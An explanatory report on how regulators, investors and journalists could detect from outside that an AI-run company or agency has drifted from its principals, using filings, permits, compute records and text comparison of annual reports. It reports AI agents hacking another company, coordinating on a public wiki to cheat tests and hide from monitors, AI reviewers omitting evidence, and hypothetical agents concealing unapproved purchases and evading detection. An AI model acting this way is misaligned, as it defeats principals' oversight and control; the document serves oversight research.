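# Signs visible from outside that an AI-run organization has drifted from its principals

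## What drift is and who is looking from outside

An AI-run organization is a company or government agency in which AI systems do most of the work and make many of the decisions, whatever titles the remaining people hold. Its principals are the people it exists to serve and obey. A company's principals are its shareholders and the board they elect. An agency's principals are the legislature that funds it, the ministers who direct it and the public they both answer to. An organization has drifted when it persistently departs from what its principals have authorized, or would authorize if they knew the facts.

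Principals should have the best view of drift, since they can demand the accounts and question the managers. Outsiders must rely on what the organization files, buys, signs and builds, and on whom it hires and lets go. Investigators have used such evidence for decades to find accounting fraud and sanctions evasion. It is not yet known whether it would also reveal that an AI-run organization had drifted from its principals, and there is no well-documented case to test the methods on.

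Small AI-run businesses already exist. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and vendors (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). An agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps on its own. In June, Fortune (2026) described how Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, sets up such ventures, with a lead agent acting as chief executive and sub-agents dealing with procurement, customers and logistics. When Andon's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. In November 2026 another company, Skyfall AI, announced in a press release that its system runs three businesses it had acquired, while a human owner sets the direction. Large companies are moving the same way. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating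 its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers use about three days of agent work for each day of their own, though the company insists that people still set the priorities.

Nothing in these accounts amounts to drift. Andon's founders wanted an AI shopkeeper and they got one.

### Two insurers

Imagine two freight insurers of the same size. The board of the first votes to give claims, pricing and most purchasing to AI agents. It approves a computing budget, closes two offices and lays off 3,000 people. A year later, the extent of automation, meaning the share of the work that AI does, is nine tenths. The firm has not drifted, because every large contract the agents sign falls under a decision the board made.

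The second insurer automates just as much, also on its board's orders. But over the following year, its purchasing agents reserve far more computing capacity than insurance claims could need. They lease a warehouse for six years through a new subsidiary and move the firm's legal work to a supplier nobody on the board has heard of. The directors approve a quarterly summary that lists all of this under "infrastructure". They never decided to make these purchases, and would refuse them if someone explained what they were.

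The two firms look much alike from outside. Both file layoff notices, spend more on computing, and stop advertising for clerks. An investigator who takes those as signs of drift will accuse the first firm as readily as the second. The difference is that the second firm's purchases don't follow from any board decision. Boards mostly keep their decisions private, so an outsider has to infer this, for instance by asking why an insurer would want the warehouse, or whether the spending fits the plans the directors have described to shareholders.

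The word "lasting" in the definition excludes a single bad contract that a manager finds and cancels. The definition also concerns what the organization does, so an outsider need not settle what its AI systems want, or whether they want anything. The clause about what principals would authorize if informed leaves room for initiative, since an agent may do something sensible that the board never considered but would happily approve. Under the same clause, a signature does not count as authorization if it rests on a misleading summary. The clause makes drift partly a matter of judgment, because nobody can observe what a board would have decided, but it seems worth keeping because without it the second insurer would not count as having drifted.

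Principals also disagree with each other, which is different from drift. A shareholder may detest a strategy that the board lawfully adopted. A newly elected legislature may dislike what an agency has been doing under the previous legislature's instructions. The agency has drifted only if it continues after it has received new instructions and had time to comply.

### How it could happen

AI systems can take control of an organization against the wishes of the people in it, or those people can give it to them. Giving it to them is usually called handoff. *Handoff*, a wiki entry that Cleo Nardo last edited in August 2026, defines it as humans granting AIs "a position of trust, decision-making, or both". The standard example is an AI company that lets its own models choose between research programs and manage relations with governments, clients and suppliers. This matters to an outside investigator,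 who would otherwise ask the clients and suppliers how the company is behaving.

In an unintentional takeover, a model gains control of the company that runs it against the wishes of many people there. It might steal passwords and lock the staff out, or become so necessary that it can dictate terms. Either way, the company has probably drifted as soon as the model starts to use its position. In an explicit handoff, the board appoints an AI as chief executive and announces it. This is not drift at first, because the principals chose it. The AI may depart from its mandate later, but the announcement at least tells outsiders when to start looking.

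Implicit handoff is much harder to see, and no public record shows when it began. The chief executive keeps the title and still attends meetings with important outsiders, but a model prepares for those meetings, writes the correspondence and does the strategic planning. The staff approve its output without seriously checking it, perhaps because their corrections would introduce more mistakes than they removed.

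In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of AI development, uses the term decision-handoff for cases where humans could still overrule the AI but in practice go along with it. His test is whom an outsider would have to study to predict what happens next. If a child king trusts his grand vizier, the king has the formal authority, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor should study the vizier. Kokotajlo separates this from trust-handoff, in which AIs could seriously harm their owners if they chose to, and the owners rely on them not to. A company could go far into both kinds of handoff without drifting, as long as its AIs kept doing what the principals wanted.

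One reader of his draft proposed a further category, "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings that an AI wrote. The second insurer's directors are in that position. Another reader found the concepts hard to pin down. A company's employees could wreck it tomorrow if they all decided to, and shareholders spend little time overseeing most companies, yet nobody describes this as shareholders handing off trust. This objection is fair, and it gives an outside observer a reason to start with conduct (what the organization bought, signed and paid for) and leave the question of who was really in charge until later.

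An AI-run organization can drift without any of its AIs scheming. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, set in either a consultancy proposing business solutions or a software team building products. The teams did better on the business goals but worse at following their behavior specifications, the written rules on how a model should act. Judging by the transcripts, the problem appeared to come from how the teams divided the work. A sub-agent with a narrow part of the problem would drop an ethical constraint that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. The gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals, and blinded human annotators also found it.

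The experiments used set tasks and rules about ethical behavior, whereas a board's instructions are more often about money and strategy. The study is therefore evidence for a mechanism but does not measure how often companies drift. Still, a board's order to sign no more long leases could disappear in the same way between a planning agent and a purchasing agent.

The people who deal with such a company would probably notice very little at first. The company still pays the technician who turns up at the data center. Customers get the service they paid for, and few of them chose it because of who worked there. Suppliers still get paid, and investors can still sell their shares. Each party watches its own contract, and an organization that has drifted has good reason to honor those contracts because it still needs electricity, chips and revenue. Investors are the most likely exception, since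 shareholders will object when someone dilutes their stake, and new investors will avoid a firm that has cheated the old ones. This restrains a company that needs new capital much more than one that can live off its sales. The reasoning is speculative, but if it is roughly right, satisfied customers and punctual payments are poor evidence that a company still obeys its board.

### Why replacing people might loosen the tie

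*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a more general reason to expect drift. It argues that economies, cultures and states stay roughly in line with what people want for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, these systems need human labor and thought to function, which limits how far they can stray from what people will tolerate. States that needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even dictators depend on guards who can refuse orders.

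Kulveit and colleagues also argue that if AI does the work, people are no longer needed and the deliberate controls weaken. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer that has no use for the strikers. Competition pushes everyone in this direction, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose to one that gives it up. The whole system can then drift even while each AI in it faithfully pursues the local goal that someone set for it. Their nearest historical parallel is rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens.

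Their subject is whole societies, but the point also applies fairly well to a single firm. In an ordinary company, a bookkeeper may refuse to enter an odd payment, a purchasing clerk may ask who ordered a warehouse, and an engineer may call a reporter. When AI agents hold those jobs, the company loses people who might have objected or told outsiders. Owners could cheaply assign other AI systems to raise objections, but the check would then depend on the same sort of system as the work.

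Human employees have also long caused drift. Managers expand their departments to gain power, salespeople chase bonuses, and occasionally a treasurer steals. Economists have studied this extensively as the principal–agent problem. A firm that replaces people with AI removes these problems, but it also loses the checks that employees provide. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions are "fairly aligned", and they argue from history and incentives, without measurements from organizations that have automated. How the two effects balance inside a company is unknown.

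They also write that, for many of the systems that concern them, "we lack external reference points to measure their degree of alignment". They still suggest some indicators, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money that AI spends unsupervised, and the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still understand it. Most of these would measure the extent of automation, so the first insurer would score as high as the second.

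Drift should be easier to detect in a single organization than in an economy, because the organization's principals have written down part of what they want. A company has a charter and board resolutions, and an agency has a statute and a budget. Outsiders can read most of an agency's documents but few board resolutions, so they start with a better standard for judging the agency.

### Observers and records

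Three kinds of outsiders have a motive to scrutinize organizations and some practice at it. Regulators check whether an organization obeys particular rules, and they can compel answers that others cannot. Investors and their analysts want to know whether a company will make money and whether its managers are telling the truth, and they will pay for information. Journalists can't compel answers, but insiders talk to them and they publish what they learn. Volunteer researchers online now do similar work.

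Of the three, regulators may have to revise the most assumptions. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, points out that most regulation assumes identifiable decision-makers whom the law can hold accountable within a known jurisdiction. Each of these assumptions is less safe when AI agents run the organization. Benedict considers both pseudonymous blockchain organizations and ordinary companies. The problem is milder for ordinary companies because they still have a named officer, though that officer may not be the one making the decisions.

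All of these observers work from traces, which are any records or physical effects of an organization's activity that an outsider can observe. Much of the useful material is routine paperwork, and the American versions are the best known.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 10-K | A US listed company's annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator | Audited accounts, a description of the business, its risks, its properties and its workforce |
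| 10-Q | The same company's report after each of the first three quarters | Unaudited accounts and important changes since the last annual report |
| 8-K | The same company's report of a major event, usually due within four business days | Large contracts outside the ordinary course of business, acquisitions, a new auditor, the departure of a director or senior officer |
| Building permit | A city or county, on the builder's application | The site, the type and size of the work, often the owner or contractor |
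| Air permit | A state or local environmental agency, on the operator's application | The number and size of generators, turbines and other sources of pollution |
| Layoff notice | A larger employer, normally 60 days before a plant closing or mass layoff | The site, the date and the number of jobs |
| Agency budget | An agency and the government's budget office, for the legislature | Money by program, often with staff numbers |

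Companies without publicly traded securities generally file no 10-K, 10-Q or 8-K, so for them the lower half of the table matters more.

### Who wrote the record

A self-report is a trace the organization writes itself, such as a 10-K. A third-party trace comes from someone else, such as a supplier's accounts, a permit record, or a satellite image. Some traces are a mix of the two. An outside auditor signs off on the accounts in a 10-K, and an air permit starts from the applicant's own figures, although officials review them and an inspector may visit. It helps to ask how many people outside the organization would have to be fooled or complicit for a given record to be wrong.

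Companies wrote misleading reports about themselves long before AI. But employees had to write those reports, and the practice was limited because some of them knew the truth, feared prosecution, or talked. In an AI-run organization, the same models may do the purchasing, keep the ledger, draft the summary for the board and prepare answers to the auditor. The executive may sign a misleading report believing it is accurate. Reports can also be wrong without any deceit, since a model that misclassifies a purchase when it buys may well misclassify it again when it reports.

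AI-written accounts of an organization's internal records can be unreliable, as the review of an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggests. During an internal test, a swarm of the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of AI agents. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that the AI agents assisting them repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI provided more complete data. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also set the terms of the review, restricted it to roughly the week of the breach and allowed the human investigators only a few days on site.

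Nolan's main story is about a different incident, in which the outside evidence reached the public first. For about two months, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a private message board to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents in the wiki's public record. On September 4 the group published its findings, and Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters revealed in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported, researchers had found similar traces on other websites. OpenAI had also sent the European Commission a confidential incident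 report, but the Commission would not say when it received it, so the public cannot tell whether the report came before or after the exposure.

This case was very favorable for outside detection. The traces were on a public website that kept a history of every edit, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. An organization that took care to hide would leave far fewer traces. The agents' activity also stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which the Nightingale researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, people at OpenAI could still stop the agents once they knew, and the episode was a lapse that the company ended and then kept quiet about, rather than drift.

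## Choosing which traces to look for

Few investigators will find a public log of edits signed with the organization's name, as the Nightingale researchers did. Most will face thousands of filings, permits and contracts, and among that many, something always looks odd. It is safer to start with one specific form of drift, work out what the organization would have to buy, sign, register, build or stop doing to drift that way, and then find out who else would have a record of it. Nuclear inspectors work this way too. They list the routes by which a state could make weapons material and look for the equipment each route needs.

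### Four forms of drift, worked backward

The second insurer's purchasing agents are accumulating computing capacity that the board never approved. They need chips or a cloud contract. If they buy chips, they also need a building, cooling, backup generators and a grid connection. The chip vendor, the landlord, the utility and the county permit office each keep a record of their part.

Computing capacity gets harder to hide as it grows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on how states could enforce an AI treaty, counts 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced as traceable to an owner. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. According to the paper, it would be difficult but possible to conceal a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). An insurer that rents 2,000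 H100-equivalents from a cloud provider is much harder to detect, because only the provider knows about the rental, and to the provider the insurer looks like an ordinary customer that pays on time.

Hiding activity from the board leaves fewer traces. A misleading summary requires no spending, and nobody outside receives a copy. But the organization has to put the hidden activity somewhere, such as in a subsidiary, under a vague budget line, or with a supplier the directors never meet. A company registry will list the subsidiary, and the supplier will have the invoices. The organization may also stop itemizing a category of spending or drop an auditor who asks questions. An investigator looking for this form of drift will usually end up looking for the hidden activity itself.

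An organization can also come to serve a party its principals never chose, such as a favored supplier, a foreign government or a clique of managers. Something of value then has to reach that party. If it is money, the recipient's accounts may show the payments. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how open sources might reveal AI systems operating outside human control, suggests watching for purchases that concentrate on fewer suppliers and for contract amendments that gradually widen an AI system's role. Losing bidders are useful witnesses because they have a motive to complain. If the benefit is information or a favorable decision, there may be no invoice.

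Continuing a program after being told to stop is the easiest form of drift to specify, because the order to stop has a date and is often public. The investigator looks for activity that should have ended, such as contractor payments, job postings or electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that satellites can show a data center under construction but probably can't show whether it is for AI. Thermal images may show that a site is in use, since constantly running chips and their cooling can keep it within a narrow temperature range all day. A building that is still warm a year after the stop order is therefore worth asking about, but the organization may have moved a lawful program into it.

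Bollinger and colleagues think open sources are unlikely to directly reveal an AI system's misuse of access that its own institution gave it, because every step it takes is formally authorized. Detection becomes more likely if the system starts acquiring resources outside the institution. This fits the four cases above, where accumulation leaves the most records and concealment from the board leaves the fewest.

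### Three tests of a trace

Working backward usually produces a long list, and three tests help to shorten it.

The first question about a trace is whether drift could happen without leaving it. The International Atomic Energy Agency grades its indicators along these lines. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, a medium one is necessary but could have another cause, and a weak one is neither. Nearly all outside traces of drift are medium or weak. Medium ones are still valuable because their absence is evidence that the activity isn't happening. No organization can run 100,000 chips without electricity, for example, so a site without enough power isn't running them. A new subsidiary, by contrast, is only one of several ways to hide a purchase, so finding none doesn't rule out a hidden purchase.

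The next question is how hard it would be for the organization to hide the trace or fake an innocent one. Experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed described an AI agent that was active on a code-hosting site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could manage. They also expected this clue to stop working, since an operator can simply tell an agent to keep office hours and take a lunch break. Hiding a substation is much harder, because it is expensive and the utility's engineers would have to go along with it.

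The last test is whether someone other than the organization produces the trace. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites. A supplier with a single very large customer may prefer not to ask what the equipment is for, but it keeps its accounts for its own shareholders and tax authority, and falsifying them to protect a customer would be a crime with little reward.

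### The likelihood ratio

A trace can do well on all three tests and still reveal nothing, because organizations that have not drifted leave it too. The likelihood ratio captures this:

likelihood ratio = P(trace if the organization has drifted) ÷ P(trace if it has not)

A trace with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the trace indicates drift, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against drift.

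Suppose 20 of 1,000 heavily automated companies have drifted (all the numbers in this example are invented). Headcount has fallen at 19 of those 20, but also at 882 of the other 980, because their boards told them to automate. Falling headcount is therefore only about 1.06 times as common among companies that have drifted as among the others (0.95 divided by 0.90). An investigator who picks a company at random has a 2% chance of picking one that has drifted. If she picks only among companies with falling headcount, her chance rises to only 2.1% (19 in 901).

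Now suppose that 6 of the 20 drifted companies have signed a long lease that fits nothing in their published plans, and so have 10 of the other 980. Such a lease is then about 29 times as common among drifted companies as among the rest, and a company that has one has a 6 in 16 chance, or 38%, of having drifted. This is an excellent trace by the standards of the subject, but 10 of the 16 companies it flags have not drifted, and it misses 14 of the 20 that have.

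*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about convincing but false AI-generated results in science, argues that the numerator, the chance of seeing a sign if the company has drifted, tends to be close to 1, so almost all the variation in the ratio comes from the denominator, the chance of seeing it if the company hasn't. Investigators easily focus on the numerator. They imagine a drifted company laying people off, then take layoffs as evidence of drift. For falling headcount, the denominator depends on how common authorized automation is. While most boards are ordering automation, the ratio will stay near 1, however precisely anyone measures the layoffs. Adding other signs of automation helps little if the same board decision caused them all.

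### Comparing conduct with what was authorized

The most practical way to rule out most innocent companies is to compare the trace with a public statement of what the principals authorized. For example, nearly every insurer has increased its spending on computing, but very few have spent three times what their directors told shareholders they would, and most of those could explain why.

A charter, statute or budget will serve, and so will a board-approved plan that the directors have described to investors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) works through the idea for a data center whose operator has declared what computing it does. The electricity meter gives a total, E, which divides into three parts:

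E = energy for declared work + energy for covert work + overhead

Covert work adds to the total energy used, so only a high total is suspicious. If the declared work is known, an inspector can estimate how much covert work could be done before the total looked too high. The operator can still hide covert work if its energy use falls within the uncertainty about the other two terms, such as how much energy each honest operation needs.

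The same applies to budgets. A single line of $400 million for "infrastructure" allows many more uses of the money than a list of sites and contracts would. Vague authorization therefore makes drift harder to detect, even if nobody intended it to.

Boards don't always announce changes of plan, so a gap between plan and conduct is a reason to ask the company for an explanation. The gap becomes serious only if the explanation is missing or false. In an AI-run organization, the agents whose conduct is in question may have drafted the plan, so it is better to compare their conduct with a statement that predates the suspected drift or that the principals wrote themselves.

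### Metrics that AI companies could report

The most detailed proposal for measuring automation is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). It sets out 14 metrics to track how far AI has taken over research at the companies that build it and whether human oversight is keeping up.

Five of the measures come from experiments, such as how often a company's safeguards catch a model that researchers have instructed to sabotage its work. Two come from staff surveys, including one on AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-written work turns out to be defective, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The remaining four describe the organization: researcher headcount, how computing is divided among uses such as training and internal AI agents, the share of research spending that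 goes to computing, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval.

Chan and colleagues think outsiders could begin estimating two of these, researcher headcount and the distribution of computing, from public sources. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for subversion incidents, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, computing's share of research spending and the distribution of computing. Outsiders can roughly estimate this last item from a company's spending, but only the company knows the details, and it has commercial reasons to keep them private.

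This division makes drift harder to detect from outside. The two public metrics mostly measure the extent of automation, as do most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggested. Headcount is a poor measure even of automation. Chan and colleagues point out that funding, the labor market and changes of strategy also affect it, and that it could hold steady or rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable at the remaining bottlenecks. Subversion incidents are much better evidence of drift, but companies would report them only in confidence, if at all.

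The lists of permissions may be the most useful item for outsiders, because they record what someone has authorized. Chan and colleagues note that a company could share a high-level summary at less risk than the full list. If a company published a rule that its AI systems may not change live software on their own, an outsider could check later incidents against it. Chan and colleagues also warn that actual practice may be looser than the list, and that companies, which would collect most of the data themselves, might understate their automation to avoid government intervention.

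Some companies already publish figures of this kind. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a general request while a person supervised. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold at which its metrics would trigger limits. Without a threshold, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's principals would accept 26%, or whether they would accept 60%.

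Good thresholds are hard to choose. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question staff about selected pieces of work, and that development stop on any piece nobody can explain. That would be a real threshold, but only auditors whom the company lets in could apply it, so a crude published limit would be more useful to everyone else.

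### Behavioral indicators and what outsiders can see of them

Another approach is to watch the AI systems themselves. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to give warning of attacks. An indicator is a behavior to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it is happening. The Cold War indicators included force deployments and buildups of equipment, which a foreign power could hope to observe. Most of the seven AI indicators require access to the system:

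- Scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply, shows up in missing or fabricated records of a model's reasoning. Outsiders don't see these.
- Model and behavior drift is the gradual decay of a model's good conduct after deployment, a narrower matter than an organization's drift. Unlogged changes to the model reveal it, again only to insiders.
- Manipulation and deception are partly visible when the targets are outside. Customers, regulators or testers posing as different customers can compare what the organization told each of them.
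- Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing the wrong goal. The report's example is a chatbot that learned to agree with users because agreement earned high ratings. Customers may notice the results, though they will find it hard to tell this from a bad policy that the board approved.
- Self-preserving behavior, such as resisting shutdown, is visible only if it keeps some outward activity going after a public order to stop.
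- Unauthorized resource acquisition is the one that outsiders have the best chance of seeing. The report would detect it through unusual software requests and network connections, but an AI system that rents servers or recruits people also leaves records with the suppliers and the recruits.

The report also defines warning levels from 0 to 5, based largely on the number and consistency of incidents in real use. An outsider could rarely place a single company on that scale, because the company decides which incidents to reveal.

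### Candidate traces

The table applies the three tests to traces from the four forms of drift, and ends with three traces that look useful but are weak. The last column gives a rough idea of the denominator. All the scores are judgments, because there is no confirmed case to calibrate them against.

| Trace | Form of drift | Does the drift require it? | Cost to hide or fake | Who produces it | How common without drift? |
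|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection far larger than the stated business needs | Accumulating resources | Yes, for large sites the organization owns | High | Utility, permit office | Rare |
| Chip or cloud purchases well above the announced plan | Accumulating resources | Yes, if the resource is computing | Medium; resellers can mask the buyer | Suppliers | Uncommon |
| New subsidiary with no clear purpose | Hiding activity from the board | No | Low; a plausible purpose is easy to invent | The organization, through a registry | Common |
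| Sudden change of auditor | Hiding activity from the board | No | High for a listed company | The organization, though the old auditor may object | Fairly common |
| Purchases concentrating on one little-known supplier | Serving an unauthorized party | Only if the benefit is money | Medium; the supplier can split into several firms | Supplier, agency procurement records | Uncommon |
| Contractor payments after a stop order | Continuing a stopped program | Usually | Medium; a new label may be enough | Contractor, agency spending records | Common for a few months, then rare |
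| Data center still running after a stop order | Continuing a stopped program | Yes, unless the program has moved | High | Satellite operator, utility | Common if the site has other uses |
| Falling headcount | Any | No | High | Labor agencies, former staff | Very common |
| Online activity around the clock | Any | No | Very low | Websites | Very common |
| Company statement that people remain in charge | Any | No | Very low | The organization | Very common |

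## Reading changes in annual reports and risk disclosures

In an annual report, directors tell shareholders what the company does and what could go wrong, so it can help outsiders learn what the principals have authorized. But the company is describing itself, and if AI runs the company, the systems under suspicion may have drafted the report. It is still worth reading because false statements can lead to fines and lawsuits, and because earlier reports stay online. Even a reader who trusts none of it can compare it with those reports and ask why the company changed a sentence it had repeated for nine years.

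### From two filings to a list of changes

An investigator starts by downloading successive filings from EDGAR, the SEC's free public database. She pairs each annual report (10-K) with the previous year's, and each quarterly report (10-Q) with the one for the same quarter a year earlier, because some businesses, such as retailers, are seasonal. She then strips out the formatting and splits the text by section. The most useful sections are usually Business, Risk Factors, Legal Proceedings and management's discussion of the results. Companies label these sections inconsistently, so software needs several passes to find the headings.

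She then pairs each passage with the most similar passage in the older filing. An unpaired passage is an addition or a deletion, and a pair that doesn't match exactly is an edit. Finally, she scores the pairs, sorts them, and reads the changes, using the scores only to decide where to start.

Jaccard similarity is the simplest score. It ignores how often a word occurs:

Jaccard similarity = different words in both passages ÷ different words in either passage

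Suppose an insurer writes "Our employees review all automated decisions" one year and "Our systems review most automated decisions" the next. The sentences share four words (our, review, automated, decisions) and together contain eight distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5.

Cosine similarity also takes account of how often each word occurs. Each passage becomes a list of word counts, a₁, a₂ and so on for the old passage and b₁, b₂ and so on for the new one:

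cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

In the insurer's sentences, every count is 0 or 1. The top of the fraction is 4, each square root is √6, and the similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. On both measures, 1 means the passages use the same words (for cosine, in the same proportions) and 0 means they have no words in common.

| Edit | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
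| "Our employees review all automated decisions" becomes "Our systems review most automated decisions" | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The same edit inside a report of 44,430 words | 1.00 | Above 0.9999 |
| "Employees review the decisions our systems make" becomes "Systems review the decisions our employees make" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Our employees review all automated decisions" becomes "Staff check every choice our software makes" | 0.08 | 0.15 |

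The second row uses the length of the average 10-K in *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), the best-known study of this kind. In a report that long, the words "employees", "systems", "all" and "most" almost certainly occur elsewhere in both versions, so the Jaccard score doesn't change. Anyone who scores only whole reports will miss that the insurer has stopped promising human review of every decision. The edit in the third row reverses who checks whom, but both scores stay at 1 because they ignore word order. In the last row, both scores fall sharply even though the meaning barely changes.

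Cohen and colleagues also used two measures that depend on word order. Minimum edit distance counts the fewest operations that turn one text into the other. For the insurer's sentence, that means deleting two words and adding two. The other measure, which they call simple similarity, divides the number of words changed in a "track changes" comparison by the average length of the two documents, then rescales the result so that identical documents score 1.

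### What changes in wording have predicted

Cohen and colleagues applied all four measures to the 10-Ks and 10-Qs that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by how closely the latest filing resembled the one from a year before. An investor who bought shares in the group whose filings had changed least, bet against the group whose filings had changed most, and held both positions for three months would have earned up to 0.58% a month, or about 7% a year. That figure weights companies by size and is adjusted for the usual risk factors.

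When Cohen and colleagues compared only the Risk Factors sections, the highest result from any version of the test was 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year. Management's discussion changed more than any other section, but its changes predicted returns less well, at 0.11% to 0.22% a month. Changes that concerned lawsuits or the top executives were also informative. Cohen and colleagues call their comparison of sections suggestive because the results varied between versions of the test.

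Companies that changed their reports a lot also later earned less and went bankrupt more often. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone. One likely reason is that shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out, so its lawyers have a motive to include such news, even if inconspicuously.

In the 10-K it filed on February 23, 2010, Baxter International, a maker of medical products, mentioned the Food and Drug Administration 71% more often than the year before, and its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often. It also changed its warning of possible "additional charges" related to the pump to "substantial additional charges". The share price didn't react to the filing. About two months later, The New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules on infusion pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares lost more than 20% in the two weeks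 around those articles.

Prices also hardly moved across the whole sample when companies filed. Earlier researchers had taken this to mean that changes in filings were no longer very informative to investors. Cohen and colleagues argue that investors weren't comparing the texts. Using the SEC's download records, they found that when more readers had downloaded both the new report and the previous one, prices reacted more at filing and drifted less afterwards. This seems plausible, because companies print last year's figures next to this year's but don't do the same with the text.

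It is less clear how much of the profit survives. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) finds that published stock-return predictors lose, on average, about 25% of their return within three years of the end of the original data, 40% within five years, and half within ten. If the effect in *Lazy Prices* followed this pattern, it would have halved by 2024. *Attentive Options Traders* (2026) finds that options traders already respond promptly to changes in 10-K wording. Even so, the asset manager Research Affiliates built an investment signal on the Jaccard similarity of filings, which it describes in *NLP for Long Horizon Factor Investing*, an article circulating in 2026.

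An investigator can mostly ignore whether trading on these changes is profitable. The profit disappears once other investors read the filings sooner, but the wording can remain just as informative. She should be concerned about how much of the original result was luck. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* puts that share at no more than about a quarter for the average predictor.

A bigger problem is that the wording predicted lower earnings, bad news and bankruptcy, and a company can drift while making plenty of money. The method also works only if the people who write the report know about the problem. Baxter's staff knew about the pump, but the people responsible for the second insurer's 10-K may never have heard of the warehouse that its purchasing agents leased without the directors' approval. In that case, the wording of the 10-K would stay the same.

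### Materiality and boilerplate

Even well-informed writers of annual reports leave out most of what happens in a company, because US securities law requires them to disclose only what is material. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. For events that may never happen, materiality depends on both the probability of the event and the size of the damage.

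By that standard, the second insurer could honestly leave out its warehouse, which would cost very little next to a year's claims. Leaving out the loss of control behind the lease would be harder to justify, because most shareholders would want to know that the board no longer decides what the company buys, even if the purchases so far were small. But someone at the company has to notice the loss of control and judge it material, possibly from the same quarterly summary that misled the directors.

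Companies write about AI risk much more than they used to. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI in the Risk Factors section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI there but not in the description of their business, which suggests that some were worried about it mainly because other companies were.

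Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read 444 sentences on AI risk from 50 of these companies. Much of the text was standard language that would fit almost any company. The most common topics were new regulation, lawsuits and falling behind competitors. Large technology companies tended to blame harms on third parties who misuse AI. None of the 50 mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, and the study's breakdown of topics has no entry for AI pursuing its own goals or for the concentration of power.

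Simple counts of AI terms are even less informative. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counted a 10-K as disclosing AI if it contained at least one AI-related term. That may help lawyers find companies to sue, but it can't distinguish the first insurer from the second.

### Incidents missing from the filings

One way to test risk disclosures is to start from things that went wrong and check whether the company had warned of them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI contributed to harm, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They used AI models to sort the incidents and the filings' passages on AI risk into the same 24 types of risk, and the models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of both.

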